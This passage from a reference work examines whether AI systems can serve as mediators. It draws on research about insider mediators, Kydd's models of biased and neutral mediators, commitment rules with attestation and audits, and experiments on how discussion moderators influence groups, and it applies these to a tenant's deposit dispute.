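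The same mediator can also be an outsider in one conflict and an insider in another. Dziatkowiec points to the Kenyan general Lazaro Sumbeiywo, who was an outsider when he mediated between Sudan and what became South Sudan, and an insider a few years later in Kenya's own crisis. To a village, even a mediator from the next valley can be an outsider. Seddik thinks that being an insider depends more on shared experience than on identity. Clingendael Academy (2023), a Dutch training institute, notes that the term has no common definition. The OSCE, Europe's regional security organisation, says that insiders are often partial to the outcome, whereas the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue usually picks insiders with no affiliation to the main political or military actors. Abdelkader Sidibe, the Centre's mediator in Mali, is accepted partly because his community was not a key actor in the conflict.

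For *Building Trust in Peace Mediation* (2023), Gehrig, Buchanan and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed practitioners. They conclude that trust, knowledge and competence usually matter more than whether a mediator is an insider. A shared identity can help at the start, but can also make it harder for the mediator to sort out the differences between two very similar groups.

Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, finds that insider mediators raise the chance of a negotiated settlement but also tend to take on the easiest conflicts. Some of their apparent success may come from which cases they choose.

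If "insider" is a loose label, it is more useful to ask which of an insider's advantages an AI could have than whether an AI can be an insider. Advocates tend to treat three of these advantages as one. An insider knows the conflict from within, stays afterwards and has to answer for what happened, and holds a position that the parties know and can allow for.

### Knowing the conflict

According to Svensson, insiders know things about the parties' resolve and strength that an outsider would struggle to learn. Sidibe knows the alliances in northern Mali, some of the secrets, and what people can say aloud.

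A language model has part of this. It may have been trained on more writing about Nicaraguan history than any pastor on the coast has read, and its designers can add local laws, past agreements and earlier disputes. But people rarely write down whether a commander's cousins will follow him into a ceasefire, and a small community that mostly speaks its own language leaves fewer texts to learn from. The AI can ask about such things in caucus, but people tell Sidibe secrets because they already trust him. These gaps hardly matter in the deposit dispute, because the photographs, receipts and tenancy agreement contain most of what a mediator needs to know.

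### Answering for the result

Svensson argues that insiders have good reason not to lie or bluff, because they will still be dealing with the parties after the talks. Espiau adds that a visiting mediator who fails risks their professional reputation, while an insider may be risking their family's future.

An AI mediator has no neighbours and loses nothing if the agreement fails. It can imitate continuity by keeping a record of every promise, asking the landlord on the due date whether the money has gone out, and reopening the talks if it hasn't. That would cover the commission's task of witnessing compliance, but it would give the parties no leverage over the mediator. The company may also have replaced the model by then, so the system checking on the agreement may not be the one that proposed it.

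The company does have something to lose, and a contract could make it lose more, for instance by letting users dismiss it or by making it pay for certain mistakes. But its concern for its reputation may not protect both parties equally. A landlord with 300 flats may use the service every month, while a tenant may use it only once, so the company has more reason to please the landlord. Shogreen, by contrast, had to go on living with people on the coast and also had relationships with the Sandinistas to protect. For the company to have a similar stake in its relationships with both sides, tenants would have to act together, for example through a union that could withdraw all its members from the service at once.

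### Allowing for a known lean

The third advantage suits software best. Let *v* be the sum a tribunal would award the tenant, *b* the mediator's steady lean towards tenants, and *u* its other errors in the case. Its estimate is

*e* = *v* + *b* + *u*

A party who knows the mediator's lean, *b*, can subtract it. Suppose a tenants' union runs the mediator, and the mediator's estimates are usually £80 too high. If it estimates £900, a landlord who knows this can read that as £820. This removes the lean but leaves the errors in *u*.

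The parties can correct for a mediator's lean only if they know its size. "We are on the side of tenants" gives only the direction, so a suspicious landlord might guess and take £300 off the mediator's estimate. Nobody can put a figure on a human mediator's lean, because no mediator has given estimates in enough cases with known results. A developer could give an AI mediator 1,000 deposit disputes that tribunals have already decided, withhold the awards, and publish the average difference between its estimates and the awards. The cases would need to be absent from the model's training data.

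However, an average can mislead. The same mediator might be accurate when the landlord has kept receipts and £160 too generous to the tenant when the landlord has not. If the two kinds of case are equally common, the average lean is £80, and subtracting £80 gives the wrong answer in both. A lean in the mediator's questions is even harder to correct, because if it never asks about the marks on the walls, the landlord has no figure to adjust.

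Parties can allow for a mediator's known bias, but the political scientist Andrew Kydd has argued that bias can also make a mediator's warnings credible, depending on what the mediator gains by lying.

### A mediator that the community chooses

An AI can't grow up on the Atlantic coast, but the people there could choose it, decide which norms it follows and dismiss it. The church and CEPAD had their mandate because both parties asked for them, and two parties could choose an AI in the same way. Respected people on each side could vouch for it. Gehrig and colleagues describe how mediators gain trust this way, but one experienced mediator told them that connections get you only the first meeting.

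Developers have tried one part of the idea. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting rules, as *Collective Constitutional AI* describes. But the participants were a sample of the public with no dispute between them, and the chatbot was not a mediator. The Israeli–Palestinian process run by Konya and colleagues did involve people from a conflict, but the organisers gave the model its drafting instructions.

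The hard part is deciding who the community is. A tenants' union and a landlords' association would give the mediator different rules about carpets, and if they could agree on the rules, many of their members' disputes would disappear. Even when a village shares norms, they may be unfair to some villagers. A mediator that faithfully applies local custom to a widow's claim to land could leave her with nothing. Human insiders can do this too, but a council of elders can change its mind after hearing her, while an AI with fixed instructions might have to wait for someone to rewrite them.

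### Two mediators, one from each side

Reid and Good offer another model, that of insiders who, in Espiau's account, work mainly with their own side. They share its political aims but not its methods, and they can tell its members things that would sound like an attack from anyone else. Each works with a counterpart on the other side, and Espiau thinks a network of partial mediators can be more impartial than a single outsider. Reid and Good persuaded people in their own communities to commit to exclusively democratic methods, and the British and Irish governments later named them as witnesses when the paramilitaries gave up their weapons. The Kluwer Mediation Blog (2018) describes a similar partnership in Northern Ireland between a Presbyterian minister and a Catholic priest, Father Gerry Reynolds.

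In a deposit dispute, the tenant and the landlord could each have their own AI mediator. The tenant's mediator would listen to the tenant, then explain that the stain is the tenant's responsibility and that getting £1,200 is unrealistic. The landlord's mediator would explain that an eleven-year-old carpet is worth almost nothing. With each party's permission, the two systems would compare what they had learned and look for a figure both could recommend. Each party would then hear the case for compromise from a mediator openly committed to that party's interests.

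This differs from giving each party an AI lawyer, because a lawyer tries to win, while these mediators would have to press their own side to make concessions. The designers would need to keep the mediators from acting like lawyers. A model told to care about the tenant might start arguing for the tenant, and two models that each argued for their own side could bargain for days.

The two chatbots might also be less independent than they look. If both run on the same underlying model, they may make the same mistake about what a carpet is worth, so their agreement on a figure would add little evidence that it is right. Using models from different companies would only partly solve this. Reid and Good had independent lives, and people who had known them for decades could judge whether each really belonged to his side, but a landlord would have only the company's word that the second chatbot was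 on their side.

Adri, the Stanford platform and the process of Konya and colleagues all use a single system for everyone. Wehr and Lederach's preferred team suggests a different pairing, with people from the conflict as the insiders and the AI as the outsider. Dziatkowiec quotes an account of "fuse breakers", outside experts whom mediators bring in to tell the parties unpleasant facts. The parties will hate them for it, so it helps that the experts can leave on the next plane. Similarly, a housing adviser whom both landlord and tenant know could leave the £900 estimate to an AI. The adviser would keep the relationship with both of them, and they could direct any anger at the software.

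## Whether a neutral mediator can be believed

An outside expert who brings the parties bad news is useful only if they believe it. One of the most common things mediators tell a party is that the other side will fight unless it gets a concession. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2002) argued that a party will believe this warning only if the mediator is partly on its side, even though a mediator with nothing to gain from either side would seem the easiest to believe. Kydd (2003) published a shorter version under the same title, and several later models of mediator bias respond to it.

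### Two warnings of war

After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate between Argentina and Britain. He sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri, the leader of Argentina's military government, that the British would fight if there was no settlement, as they later did. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight."

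By June 1999, NATO had been bombing Serbia for months over its expulsion of Albanians from Kosovo. That month, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. A Russian source quoted by Kydd recalled telling the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the possibility of a ground attack seriously. Milošević accepted a deal only slightly better than the one Serbia had rejected that spring.

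Kydd attributes the difference to the messengers' loyalties. Haig admitted that he sympathized with the British, and he would have wanted Argentina to withdraw whether or not Britain was bluffing, so Galtieri had reason to discount the warning. Russia sided with Serbia, so it had no reason to urge a concession it thought unnecessary.

These cases illustrate the theory but are weak tests of it. Haig leaned towards the opponent, so the Falklands case is an example of the trouble with a mediator biased against you and provides little evidence about a neutral one. In Kosovo, Milošević had to consider the bombing as well as Chernomyrdin's advice. Kydd also cites a rival account by Andrew Stigler, in which Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims and the threat of invasion did not matter much. The claim about neutral mediators therefore rests on Kydd's mathematical model.

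### How the model works

Two players divide something worth 1. Player 1 has a share *s* and is content with the present division, but player 2 may be willing to fight over it. In the deposit dispute, player 1 would be the landlord, who already holds the £1,200, and a fight would be a tribunal case.

Player 1 demands a share *x*, and player 2 either accepts the rest, 1 − *x*, or fights. Player 1 wins a fight with probability *p*, which is smaller than its present share, *s*. Fighting takes *c*₁ from player 1 and *c*₂ from player 2, whoever wins, so player 1 expects *p* − *c*₁ from a fight and player 2 expects 1 − *p* − *c*₂. Only player 2 knows *c*₂. Player 2 is "tough" if it would rather fight than keep the present division (*c*₂ < *s* − *p*), and "soft" otherwise.

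The mediator receives a signal of whether player 2 is tough or soft. The signal is wrong with probability ε, which is less than a half. The mediator then tells player 1 what the signal was, or lies about it. Economists call such a message cheap talk because it affects the outcome only if it changes what player 1 does. Player 1 then makes a demand.

The mediator's own payoff is

*m* · *x* if the players reach a deal, and

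*m* · *p* − *c*_m if they fight.

The number *m* measures the mediator's bias. The mediator wants player 1 to get more of the prize if *m* is positive and less if *m* is negative. A neutral mediator has *m* = 0, so it does not care how the players divide the prize and only wants to avoid the cost *c*_m that it bears if they fight.

If player 1 believes the mediator and hears that player 2 is tough, it demands less, which makes a fight less likely. A mediator with *m* = 0 therefore always does best to announce that player 2 is tough, whatever its signal was. Player 1 can work this out, so it learns nothing from the announcement and makes the same demand it would have made without a mediator. Even if the mediator is telling the truth, as Haig was, player 1 cannot tell.

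A mediator that favours player 1 has a reason to report a soft opponent, because player 1 can then demand more. Player 1 can therefore believe the mediator when it reports a tough opponent, because it would have said so if the opponent were soft.

### An example with numbers

The following example, worked out for this reference, applies Kydd's formulas and uses Kydd's values for most quantities: *p* = 0.4, *s* = 0.6, ε = 0.4, *c*₁ = 0.3 and *c*_m = 0.3. Player 2's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

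Player 2 is tough if its cost is below 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which has a probability of 40%. A signal that is right 60% of the time shifts this figure. After a "tough" signal, the probability that player 2 really is tough is

(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 50%,

and after a "soft" signal it is 0.16 / 0.52, or about 31%.

Write *t* for the probability that player 2 is tough. For a demand *x* between 0.4 and 0.6, player 2 fights with probability 5*t*(*x* − 0.4), because only a tough opponent with a cost below *x* − 0.4 will refuse. Player 1 expects 0.1 from a fight, so its payoff is

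*x* − 5*t*(*x* − 0.4)(*x* − 0.1),

which is largest at *x* = 0.25 + 0.1/*t*. With no mediator, *t* = 0.4 and player 1 demands 0.5. If it believes a "tough" report it demands 0.45, and if it believes a "soft" report it demands 0.575. The chance of a fight then depends on the signal the mediator received and the report it gave:

| Signal the mediator received | It reports "tough" (demand 0.45) | It reports "soft" (demand 0.575) |
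|---|---|---|
| Tough | 12.5% | 43.8% |
| Soft | 7.7% | 26.9% |

A neutral mediator wants the lower risk, which is in the "tough" column in both rows.

If the mediator favours player 1, an honest report after a "soft" signal raises the chance of a fight by 19.2 percentage points, which lowers the mediator's payoff by 0.3 × 0.192, or about 0.058. It also raises player 1's expected share, counting a fight as worth *p*, by about 0.082, which adds 0.082*m* to the mediator's payoff. The mediator therefore gains from honesty if *m* is above about 0.71. After a "tough" signal, a mediator that favours player 1 too strongly would mislead it into making a reckless demand. The same calculation shows that *m* must be below about 1.71 for the mediator to be honest. A mediator with exactly player 1's preferences has *m* = 1 and tells the truth in both cases.

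In this example, a mediator does not make peace more likely even if player 1 believes it. The chance of a fight is 20% with or without an honest mediator, because the larger demands after "soft" reports offset the smaller ones after "tough" reports. Player 1's expected payoff rises from 0.420 to about 0.428, while player 2's falls from 0.510 to about 0.499.

The 2002 paper shows when mediation does better than this. If player 1 thinks its opponent is probably tough, it will give way without help, and a credible mediator can only embolden it. In the example, with costs of up to 0.3, mediation raises the chance of a fight from zero to about 3%. If player 1 thinks its opponent is probably soft, a warning it believes can hold it back. With costs of up to 0.7, mediation lowers the chance of a fight from about 29% to 21%. Kydd expects mediators to be called in mostly for stubborn disputes, where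 mediation helps or does no harm.

### Which messages the argument covers

Kydd's model is about what the other side is prepared to do. The 2002 paper allows that unbiased mediators may have a role when both parties are unsure about the same outside fact, such as the effects of an agreement. An estimate of £900 for the tribunal's award in the deposit dispute is information of this kind. A mediator that only wanted a settlement could still distort the estimate by privately telling the landlord to expect an award of £1,000 and the tenant to expect £800. But if it must give both the same figure, any distortion that makes one party more willing to settle will make the other less willing, so the mediator has much less to gain from it.

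But a landlord may have no reason to believe a mediator's warning that the tenant is ready to file a claim. Suppose the company behind an AI mediator trains it to maximise the share of disputes that settle. The mediator may favour neither landlords nor tenants, but it now resembles Kydd's mediator with *m* = 0. Whatever the tenant has said in caucus, a warning that a claim is coming is the message most likely to move the landlord towards a settlement. A landlord who knows how the company trained the system should therefore ignore the warning, even when it is true. Giving a mediator no goal except agreement is the best-known way to make it neutral, but it also makes the mediator's warnings worthless.

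This strengthens the case for two AI mediators, one working with each party, because a landlord has more reason to listen to a warning from a system on the landlord's side. However, Kydd notes that a mediator close to one side may be able to tell that side little about the other. Haig could judge British resolve because of his long dealings with British officials, but those dealings also made him useless to the Argentines. The landlord's AI would have to learn about the tenant from the tenant's AI, which has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

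The 2002 paper, unlike the published version, explains why a tenant would agree to a mediator that leans towards the landlord. A soft player 2 would like to refuse, because the mediator may reveal that it is soft. But if only soft players refuse, refusing reveals the same thing. All types therefore accept, provided everyone expects that a player who refuses has something to hide. This depends heavily on the social norm, because the arrangement would fail if people took refusal as a sign of strength. The expectation may not hold for tenants, who have plenty of innocent reasons to turn down a landlords' chatbot.

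### Honesty and reputation

Kydd's model assumes that the mediator does not mind lying. In a later article on how mediators build trust, Kydd (2006) states explicitly that the mediators in the theory have "no intrinsic commitment to honesty". Many human mediators do have such a commitment, and developers try to train one into language models.

The example shows how strong it has to be. A neutral mediator with a "soft" signal can cut the risk of a fight by 19.2 percentage points if it lies. Let a lie cost it an amount *l*. It tells the truth if

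*l* > 0.192 × *c*_m,

so it must mind telling a lie about a fifth as much as it minds a war. This does not seem much to ask. But player 1 has to know that the mediator feels this way, and a dishonest mediator would profess the same scruples. The remaining problem is one of evidence, and a developer can do more about that than a diplomat can.

Reputation may be evidence of a mediator's honesty, because a mediator caught lying will lose future work. Kydd acknowledged this in 2002 but pointed out a difficulty. If player 1 takes seriously a warning that player 2 will fight, and gives way, nobody finds out whether the warning was true.

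An AI mediator that handles thousands of disputes can partly escape this problem, because an auditor can check its records. In the example, an honest mediator warns that the opponent is tough in 48% of cases, so an auditor would notice one that always gave this warning. A mediator that gave it at random in 48% of cases would be harder to catch. The auditor would need cases where a landlord ignored the warning, to see whether the tenant filed a claim. Half of the opponents an honest mediator calls tough are tough, compared with only 40% if the warnings are random. About 400 checkable cases would be enough to tell these rates apart with some confidence. But landlords who ignore warnings may have unusual tenants, so the auditor would have to compare similar cases.

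### A preference for the middle

Kydd's first model covers a mediator who favours one side or is indifferent, but not one who wants a fair compromise. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), a draft of the 2006 article, adds this mediator and examines a different job, persuading two suspicious parties to trust each other.

Each party can cooperate, for instance by disarming under a peace treaty, or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A party that defects while the other cooperates gets *b*, and the other suffers a loss. A party is trustworthy if its *b* is at most 1, since it then gains nothing by cheating a cooperative partner. The mediator has some information about both parties and tells each whether the other is trustworthy.

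The mediator earns a reward ρ if both parties cooperate, and a payoff β if one cheats the other. Both parties can believe the mediator only if β is negative whichever of them cheats, meaning that it prefers no deal to one in which either side exploits the other. A mediator that only wants cooperation has β = 0, so it loses nothing by vouching for everybody. A mediator biased towards one party benefits when that party exploits the other, so it will vouch for that party whether or not that party plans to cheat.

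A simplified version shows what this would mean for an AI. Suppose the landlord has promised to pay £900 next month if the tenant withdraws the claim today, and the mediator must decide whether to vouch for the landlord. It estimates that the landlord will pay with probability θ. If vouching leads the tenant to withdraw, the mediator's expected payoff is θρ + (1 − θ)β, where ρ is its payoff if the landlord pays and β its payoff if not. If it stays silent and the deal falls through, it gets 0. With ρ = 1 and β = 0, it vouches for a landlord with any chance of paying. If β is −3 instead, it vouches only when θ is above 75%. A developer can choose these numbers. Scoring the mediator on signed agreements sets β at zero. Checking a month later whether the landlord paid, and penalising the mediator heavily if not, makes β negative.

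According to Kydd, the attitude a mediator needs to be believed comes from moderate preferences. A mediator that prefers the proposed compromise to either side's complete victory has reason to warn each party against being cheated, as long as it does not fear conflict too much. Kydd describes such a mediator as "in a sense biased towards both sides". He adds in the 2006 article that a mediator's wish to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference.

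Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from differing definitions. In a 2006 model similar to Kydd's first, Robert Rauchhaus found that neutral mediators can be credible even about resolve. But as Kydd explains, Rauchhaus calls a mediator neutral if its favourite outcome lies between the two settlements under discussion, while Kydd's unbiased mediator has no favourite outcome. In a third model, Alastair Smith and Allan Stam found that biased mediators are not credible about the parties' military power, but their biased mediator does not care about the cost of war, whereas Kydd's does. In all three models, the parties will not believe a mediator who cares only about peace.

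Rauchhaus's neutral mediator therefore has a position, so Rauchhaus is not a defence of mediators with no view. An AI would be closer to what the theory recommends if it thought £900 was fair and disliked a payment of £300 as much as one of £1,200 plus damages. It could still treat both parties alike.

### A mediator bound by a rule

Other economists keep the mediator neutral but remove its freedom to choose what to say. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) study a mediator that knows only what the parties tell it in private. Before hearing them, it commits to a rule that turns each pair of reports into a proposal.

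The following example uses invented numbers and is solved from their equations. Two companies dispute an asset worth £1 million, and going to court would use up a fifth of its value. Each company is equally likely to have a strong or a weak case, and knows only its own. In court, two equally matched companies would expect £400,000 each, while a strong company facing a weak one would expect £640,000 and leave the other £160,000. A strong company therefore expects £520,000 on average from going to court, so it turns down an even split, which would give it £500,000.

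The best rule for the mediator is as follows:

- If both companies say they are weak, it proposes an even split.
- If one says it is strong and the other weak, it proposes £640,000 for the strong one in about 69% of cases, and an even split in the other 31%.
- If both say they are strong, it proposes an even split in about 43% of cases. In the other 57% it ends the mediation, and they go to court.

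A strong company offered £500,000 cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. Given the odds in the rule, there is about a 42% chance that the opponent is weak, so going to court is worth exactly £500,000 on average. The company therefore accepts, although it would have refused if it had known that the opponent was weak.

The last part of the rule removes the companies' incentive to lie. If the mediator never walked away, a weak company could expect about £549,000 by claiming to be strong and £451,000 by telling the truth. The risk of ending up in court lowers what it could expect from lying to £451,000 as well. Under this rule, the companies go to court in about 14% of cases. If they told each other their strengths directly, they would go to court in about 21% of cases under the best comparable arrangement. The paper's main result is that an arbitrator with the power to impose its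 decisions would do no better than the mediator's 14%.

This mediator has no view of who is right. It keeps each party's secrets from the other but deceives neither, because both know the rule and the odds before they say anything. Its weak point is the promise to walk away. Two companies with strong cases would both prefer an even split to court, and a mediator who wants them to settle will be strongly tempted to propose one. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that if the mediator cannot commit to the rule, mediation may work no better than direct talks.

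A bound mediator helps with some secrets more than others. Hörner and colleagues compare their result with work by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who found that a go-between has no advantage over direct talks. In Fey and Ramsay's model, the parties' secrets are about how costly they find a war, while in Hörner and colleagues' model, they are about who would win it. In the deposit dispute, a landlord's knowledge that the carpet is eleven years old affects who would win, while a tenant's dread of filling in tribunal forms affects how costly the fight would feel. By this reasoning, an AI that only carries messages about how determined each party is may add very little.

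Salamanca's *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* models a mediator that is likewise bound to a public plan, but the plan may favour one side. One party knows something that matters to a decision the other must make. A biased mediator chooses the plan that will, on average, serve its own side best. For most combinations of the model's parameters, mediators biased in opposite directions produce the same results. The results differ when the two parties' interests diverge sharply. A mediator working for the informed party then protects it by revealing nothing, while one working for the decision-maker can still pass on something useful.

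Salamanca objects to Kydd's assumption that the mediator already knows something about the parties. Haig, for example, most likely became convinced of British resolve by talking to the British. Kydd anticipated this objection, arguing that states have intelligence services and other sources, and that any party with a reason to bluff its opponent will also bluff the mediator. An AI mediator in a commercial dispute has no intelligence service, and most of what it knows comes from the parties and their documents. It is therefore closer to the mediators in the models of Salamanca and of Hörner and colleagues, where commitment matters more than bias.

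### Whether software can supply the commitment

Kydd dismisses the mediator of economic theory, who is bound to follow a rule, as "really an automaton", since no statesman who wants peace would deliberately let talks fail after learning enough to save them. An AI mediator is an automaton, so its designers can build the rule in. A language model can interview the parties and write the messages, while a few lines of ordinary code take two reports and a random number and return a proposal. Convincing two wary parties that the system works this way is harder.

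If the company publishes the code, the parties or an expert they trust can read the rule, but that doesn't prove that the company's server is running the same code. Remote attestation can help. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement that identifies it exactly, which the parties can compare with the published version. They must then trust the chip maker, which has little reason to favor either side in a dispute over a carpet.

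Logs would let someone check afterwards whether the mediator kept to its rule, but the parties cannot see all of them. A strong company would be furious to find that it had accepted £500,000 from a weak opponent, and a weak company that expected the logs to be disclosed would never have admitted its weakness. An independent auditor could read the logs instead, or the company running the mediator could publish totals. In the example, the mediator should have walked away from about 57% of the disputes in which both sides claimed to be strong. A much lower figure would show that it had broken its rule.

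Attestation is much less informative about the language model. It can establish which model and instructions produced a message, but nobody can tell whether the model will exaggerate a tenant's resolve by inspecting its billions of parameters, only by testing how it behaves. Attestation also can't establish that the program's inputs are accurate. If a company's confidence leads the interviewing model to record a weak case as strong, the code will correctly apply the rule to a false report. The commitment is therefore most convincing where the language model has the least discretion.

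Cheap software also creates problems that human mediators don't. If a human mediator walks out, the parties may need weeks to find another, but they can replace an AI within minutes by opening a new session with the same service or a competitor. A weak company therefore has less to fear from bluffing. A contract could bar the parties from trying again for six months, but both might want to cancel that clause once the talks had failed. A strong company that could run the same dispute ten times would also probably see the £640,000 proposal at least once, and would then know that its opponent was weak. The system must therefore draw its random number once per dispute and keep to the result. Its operator must not be able to redraw either, or it could keep doing so until the parties settled.

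AI agents that negotiate for people or firms could check such a mediator more easily than their clients could. An agent could read the rule, verify the signature and test the system on thousands of invented disputes before agreeing to take part. The agent would still have private information and a reason to bluff, so the mediator would have to give up some possible deals. If one company supplied both the mediator and one of the agents, the other side would want proof that the two shared no information.

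A simpler way to keep the mediator from exaggerating a warning like Haig's is to have the AI report how many tenants in similar disputes went on to file a claim, instead of judging this tenant's resolve from a private caucus. If 310 of the last 1,000 did, the landlord could have that figure checked. The landlord would lose whatever the caucus might have revealed about this particular tenant, but the tenant could speak freely there.

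### What the record of real mediations shows

Mediation itself has a fairly good record. Kydd cites William Dixon's study of 640 disputes between states since the Second World War, which found that mediation and communication were associated with less escalation and more peaceful settlements. In Barbara Walter's research on civil wars, governments and rebels were 39% more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than without one.

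Evidence on biased mediators is more mixed. Christopher Gelpi examined mediation by state leaders in international crises between 1918 and 1988 and found that the side that started the crisis did worse when the mediator was its ally. This fits Kydd's prediction that a biased mediator succeeds by getting concessions from its own side. Kydd concedes that many of these mediators were great powers, which could have relied on rewards and threats as well as on credible advice. Patrick Regan found that conflicts lasted longer after neutral interventions than after biased ones, but his study covers third-party interventions in general, so it is weak evidence about the credibility of a message.

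The direction of the bias may matter too. According to Salamanca, a 2007 study of civil wars by Isak Svensson found that mediators biased towards the government were effective, while those biased towards the rebels had no significant effect. Salamanca suggests that when the two sides' interests conflict severely, a mediator who protects the rebels will keep their secrets, so the government learns nothing that would help it risk a deal. Svensson has argued that bias helps in a different way, by letting a mediator make sure that the parties carry out the provisions its own side cares about. Both explanations could hold for governments that mediate, but only the first has much bearing on an AI with no troops or aid to offer.

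*Leanings and Dealings*, which covers every civil war mediation by an international organisation between 1975 and 2004, comes closest to testing a mediator with ties to both sides. Organisations whose member states supported both sides did better than organisations whose members supported neither. The more successful organisations resemble Kydd's mediator who is biased towards everyone. But organisations with strong trade leverage also did better, and members who support the combatants can withdraw that support, so the advantage may again have come from power.

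These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Bias can mean being allied with one side, arming it or preferring a particular settlement, and a government may do any of these without the others. Burcu Savun has argued that scholars also count a wide range of activities as mediation, and that bias might help with some and hinder others, a point Salamanca takes up. Great powers dominate the well-known cases, but single states make up less than a third of the mediators in international crises, according to figures that Hörner and colleagues cite.

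Selection is a deeper problem. Pospieszna and Schneider (2014) analysed all mediation attempts in civil wars between 1945 and 2004, and their results support the assumption that mediated disputes are not a random sample. Mediators don't pick their cases at random either. Suppose that 70% of easy conflicts settle and 30% of hard ones do, whoever mediates. If biased mediators take 80 easy conflicts and 20 hard ones, 62 of their 100 cases will settle. If neutral mediators take 20 easy conflicts and 80 hard ones, only 38 will. Bias would appear to raise the settlement rate by 24 percentage points even though it had no effect. Statisticians can adjust for the difficulty of a conflict only as far as they can measure it, and a mediator working on the conflict often knows more about its difficulty than any dataset records.

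A company that runs an AI mediator could avoid this problem because it can assign disputes at random, which foreign ministries cannot do with wars. With the parties' consent, it could randomly assign small disputes to a version that openly leans towards one side, a version that prefers a middle-ground settlement or a version that has no preference. It could then compare how often each party acted on the same warning.

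## How far a mediator's opinion moves the parties

In Kydd's models, a mediator changes a party's behavior only by telling it something the party has reason to believe. Experiments on group discussion suggest that people can be influenced more easily than this. This matters for a mediator that withholds its opinion, because its silence benefits the parties only if it doesn't influence them in other ways. For a mediator that declares its opinion, the question is whether people can correct for a slant they know about.

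### Choosing coursework at Yale

Spada and Vreeland's *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013) reports the first experiment to assign opinions to discussion moderators at random. In the autumn of 2007, the 107 students in a Yale politics course voted on their own coursework. One vote was between three short papers and a short paper plus a long one. The other was between a single exam on the whole course and a midterm plus a final on the later lectures. The results were binding, and the students did not know they were taking part in an experiment.

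The students talked for 15 minutes before each secret ballot, in 24 groups of about five, each moderated by a graduate student. Some moderators read a neutral script. The others read three short statements in favour of one option, at the start, halfway through and just before the vote. They also nodded when students agreed with that option and shook their heads when students didn't. For example, one who favoured the long paper told the group that coming up with ideas is the hardest part of writing, and that three papers need three ideas. Some of these moderators felt that the script kept them from influencing anyone.

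The table shows the share of students who voted for the more popular option in each case.

| Vote | Neutral moderator | Moderator favoured the popular option | Moderator favoured the unpopular option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three short papers | 83% (34 of 41) | 97% (33 of 34) | 62.5% (20 of 32) |
| Midterm and later final | 94% (46 of 49) | 97% (30 of 31) | 74% (20 of 27) |

With a neutral moderator, 7 of 41 students (17%) voted for the long paper, compared with 8 who had wanted it in a survey before the discussion. When the moderator argued for the long paper, 12 of 32 (37.5%) voted for it, compared with 4 beforehand. The difference between the two votes is about 20 percentage points. In the vote on exams, moderators who argued for the single exam cut support for the popular alternative by about 20 points, although two of the seven students who did not choose the alternative said they were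 indifferent.

Arguing for the popular option had less effect, but support for it had little room to rise. Since 94% already wanted a midterm, support could rise by only 6 points, and it rose by 3. In the vote on papers, it could rise by 17 points and rose by 14. Because of this ceiling, the experiment does not show whether a moderator can more easily win support for a minority view than reinforce a majority view.

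The sizes are also uncertain. For the long paper, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 41 points. Spada and Vreeland calculated it as if the students were independent, although those in the same group heard the same moderator and discussion. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between members of a group would widen the interval to roughly −3 to 44. Adjusting for what each student wanted beforehand makes the estimate more precise and raises it to 23 points. The moderators probably did change votes, but there is little reason to expect the same 20-point effect in another setting.

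It is also unclear which part of the treatment worked, because each statement combined an endorsement with an argument, and the nods added approval. The arguments used information that the professor had already given the whole class, so the students learned little that was new, but a well-timed reminder can still persuade. In the £1,200 deposit dispute, an AI mediator could explain the rule on ordinary wear without giving a view of this landlord's claim. That explanation will move the parties much less than an opinion would if endorsements cause most of the effect, but perhaps almost as much if arguments do. An experimenter could find out by giving some groups only the endorsement, some only the argument, some both and some neither. This would be easy with an AI moderator, because software can keep to a script without adding nods.

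The students were not in a dispute and did not stand to lose £900 by agreeing with the moderator. Parties with money at stake may resist more. But Spada and Vreeland suspect that their experiment understates moderators' influence in many real meetings, where moderators have power over the participants. At budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, Spada watched moderators warn that anyone who criticised the city government would get no money for their projects. An AI mediator has no such power, but people may see it as an expert. In a laboratory experiment by Ju Yeon Park that Spada and Vreeland cite, moderators with more expertise had more influence.

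### Moderators who keep their opinions to themselves

Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. The organisers randomly chose civil society leaders and public officials to lead the discussion groups. According to Spada and Vreeland's summary, differences between leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation in the groups' conclusions, and opinions moved towards the leaders' preferences. The researchers recorded those preferences a week afterwards, so the groups might have influenced the leaders instead. This seems unlikely, because the leaders would have had to be both very persuasive and very easily persuaded.

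Because these leaders had no script, they could have conveyed their preferences by arguing openly, or through the questions they asked and the way they summed up. So the study is good evidence that the choice of moderator matters, but it doesn't show how much of the effect would have remained if the leaders had kept quiet about their views.

An experiment by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues comes closer to testing this. *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, describes three studies with 3,128 Americans in 330 groups. In two of them, with about 2,400 participants, the researchers randomly assigned moderators to an active or a passive role. The moderator's role made no difference to participants' views afterwards. Unlike Spada and Vreeland's moderators, these moderators expressed no views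 of their own.

This is encouraging for a mediator that intervenes a lot but gives no opinion. However, comparing average opinion under active and passive moderators can miss influence in opposite directions. If half the active moderators nudged their groups to the left and half to the right, the two averages would be the same. A single AI system that ran all the groups would nudge them all the same way.

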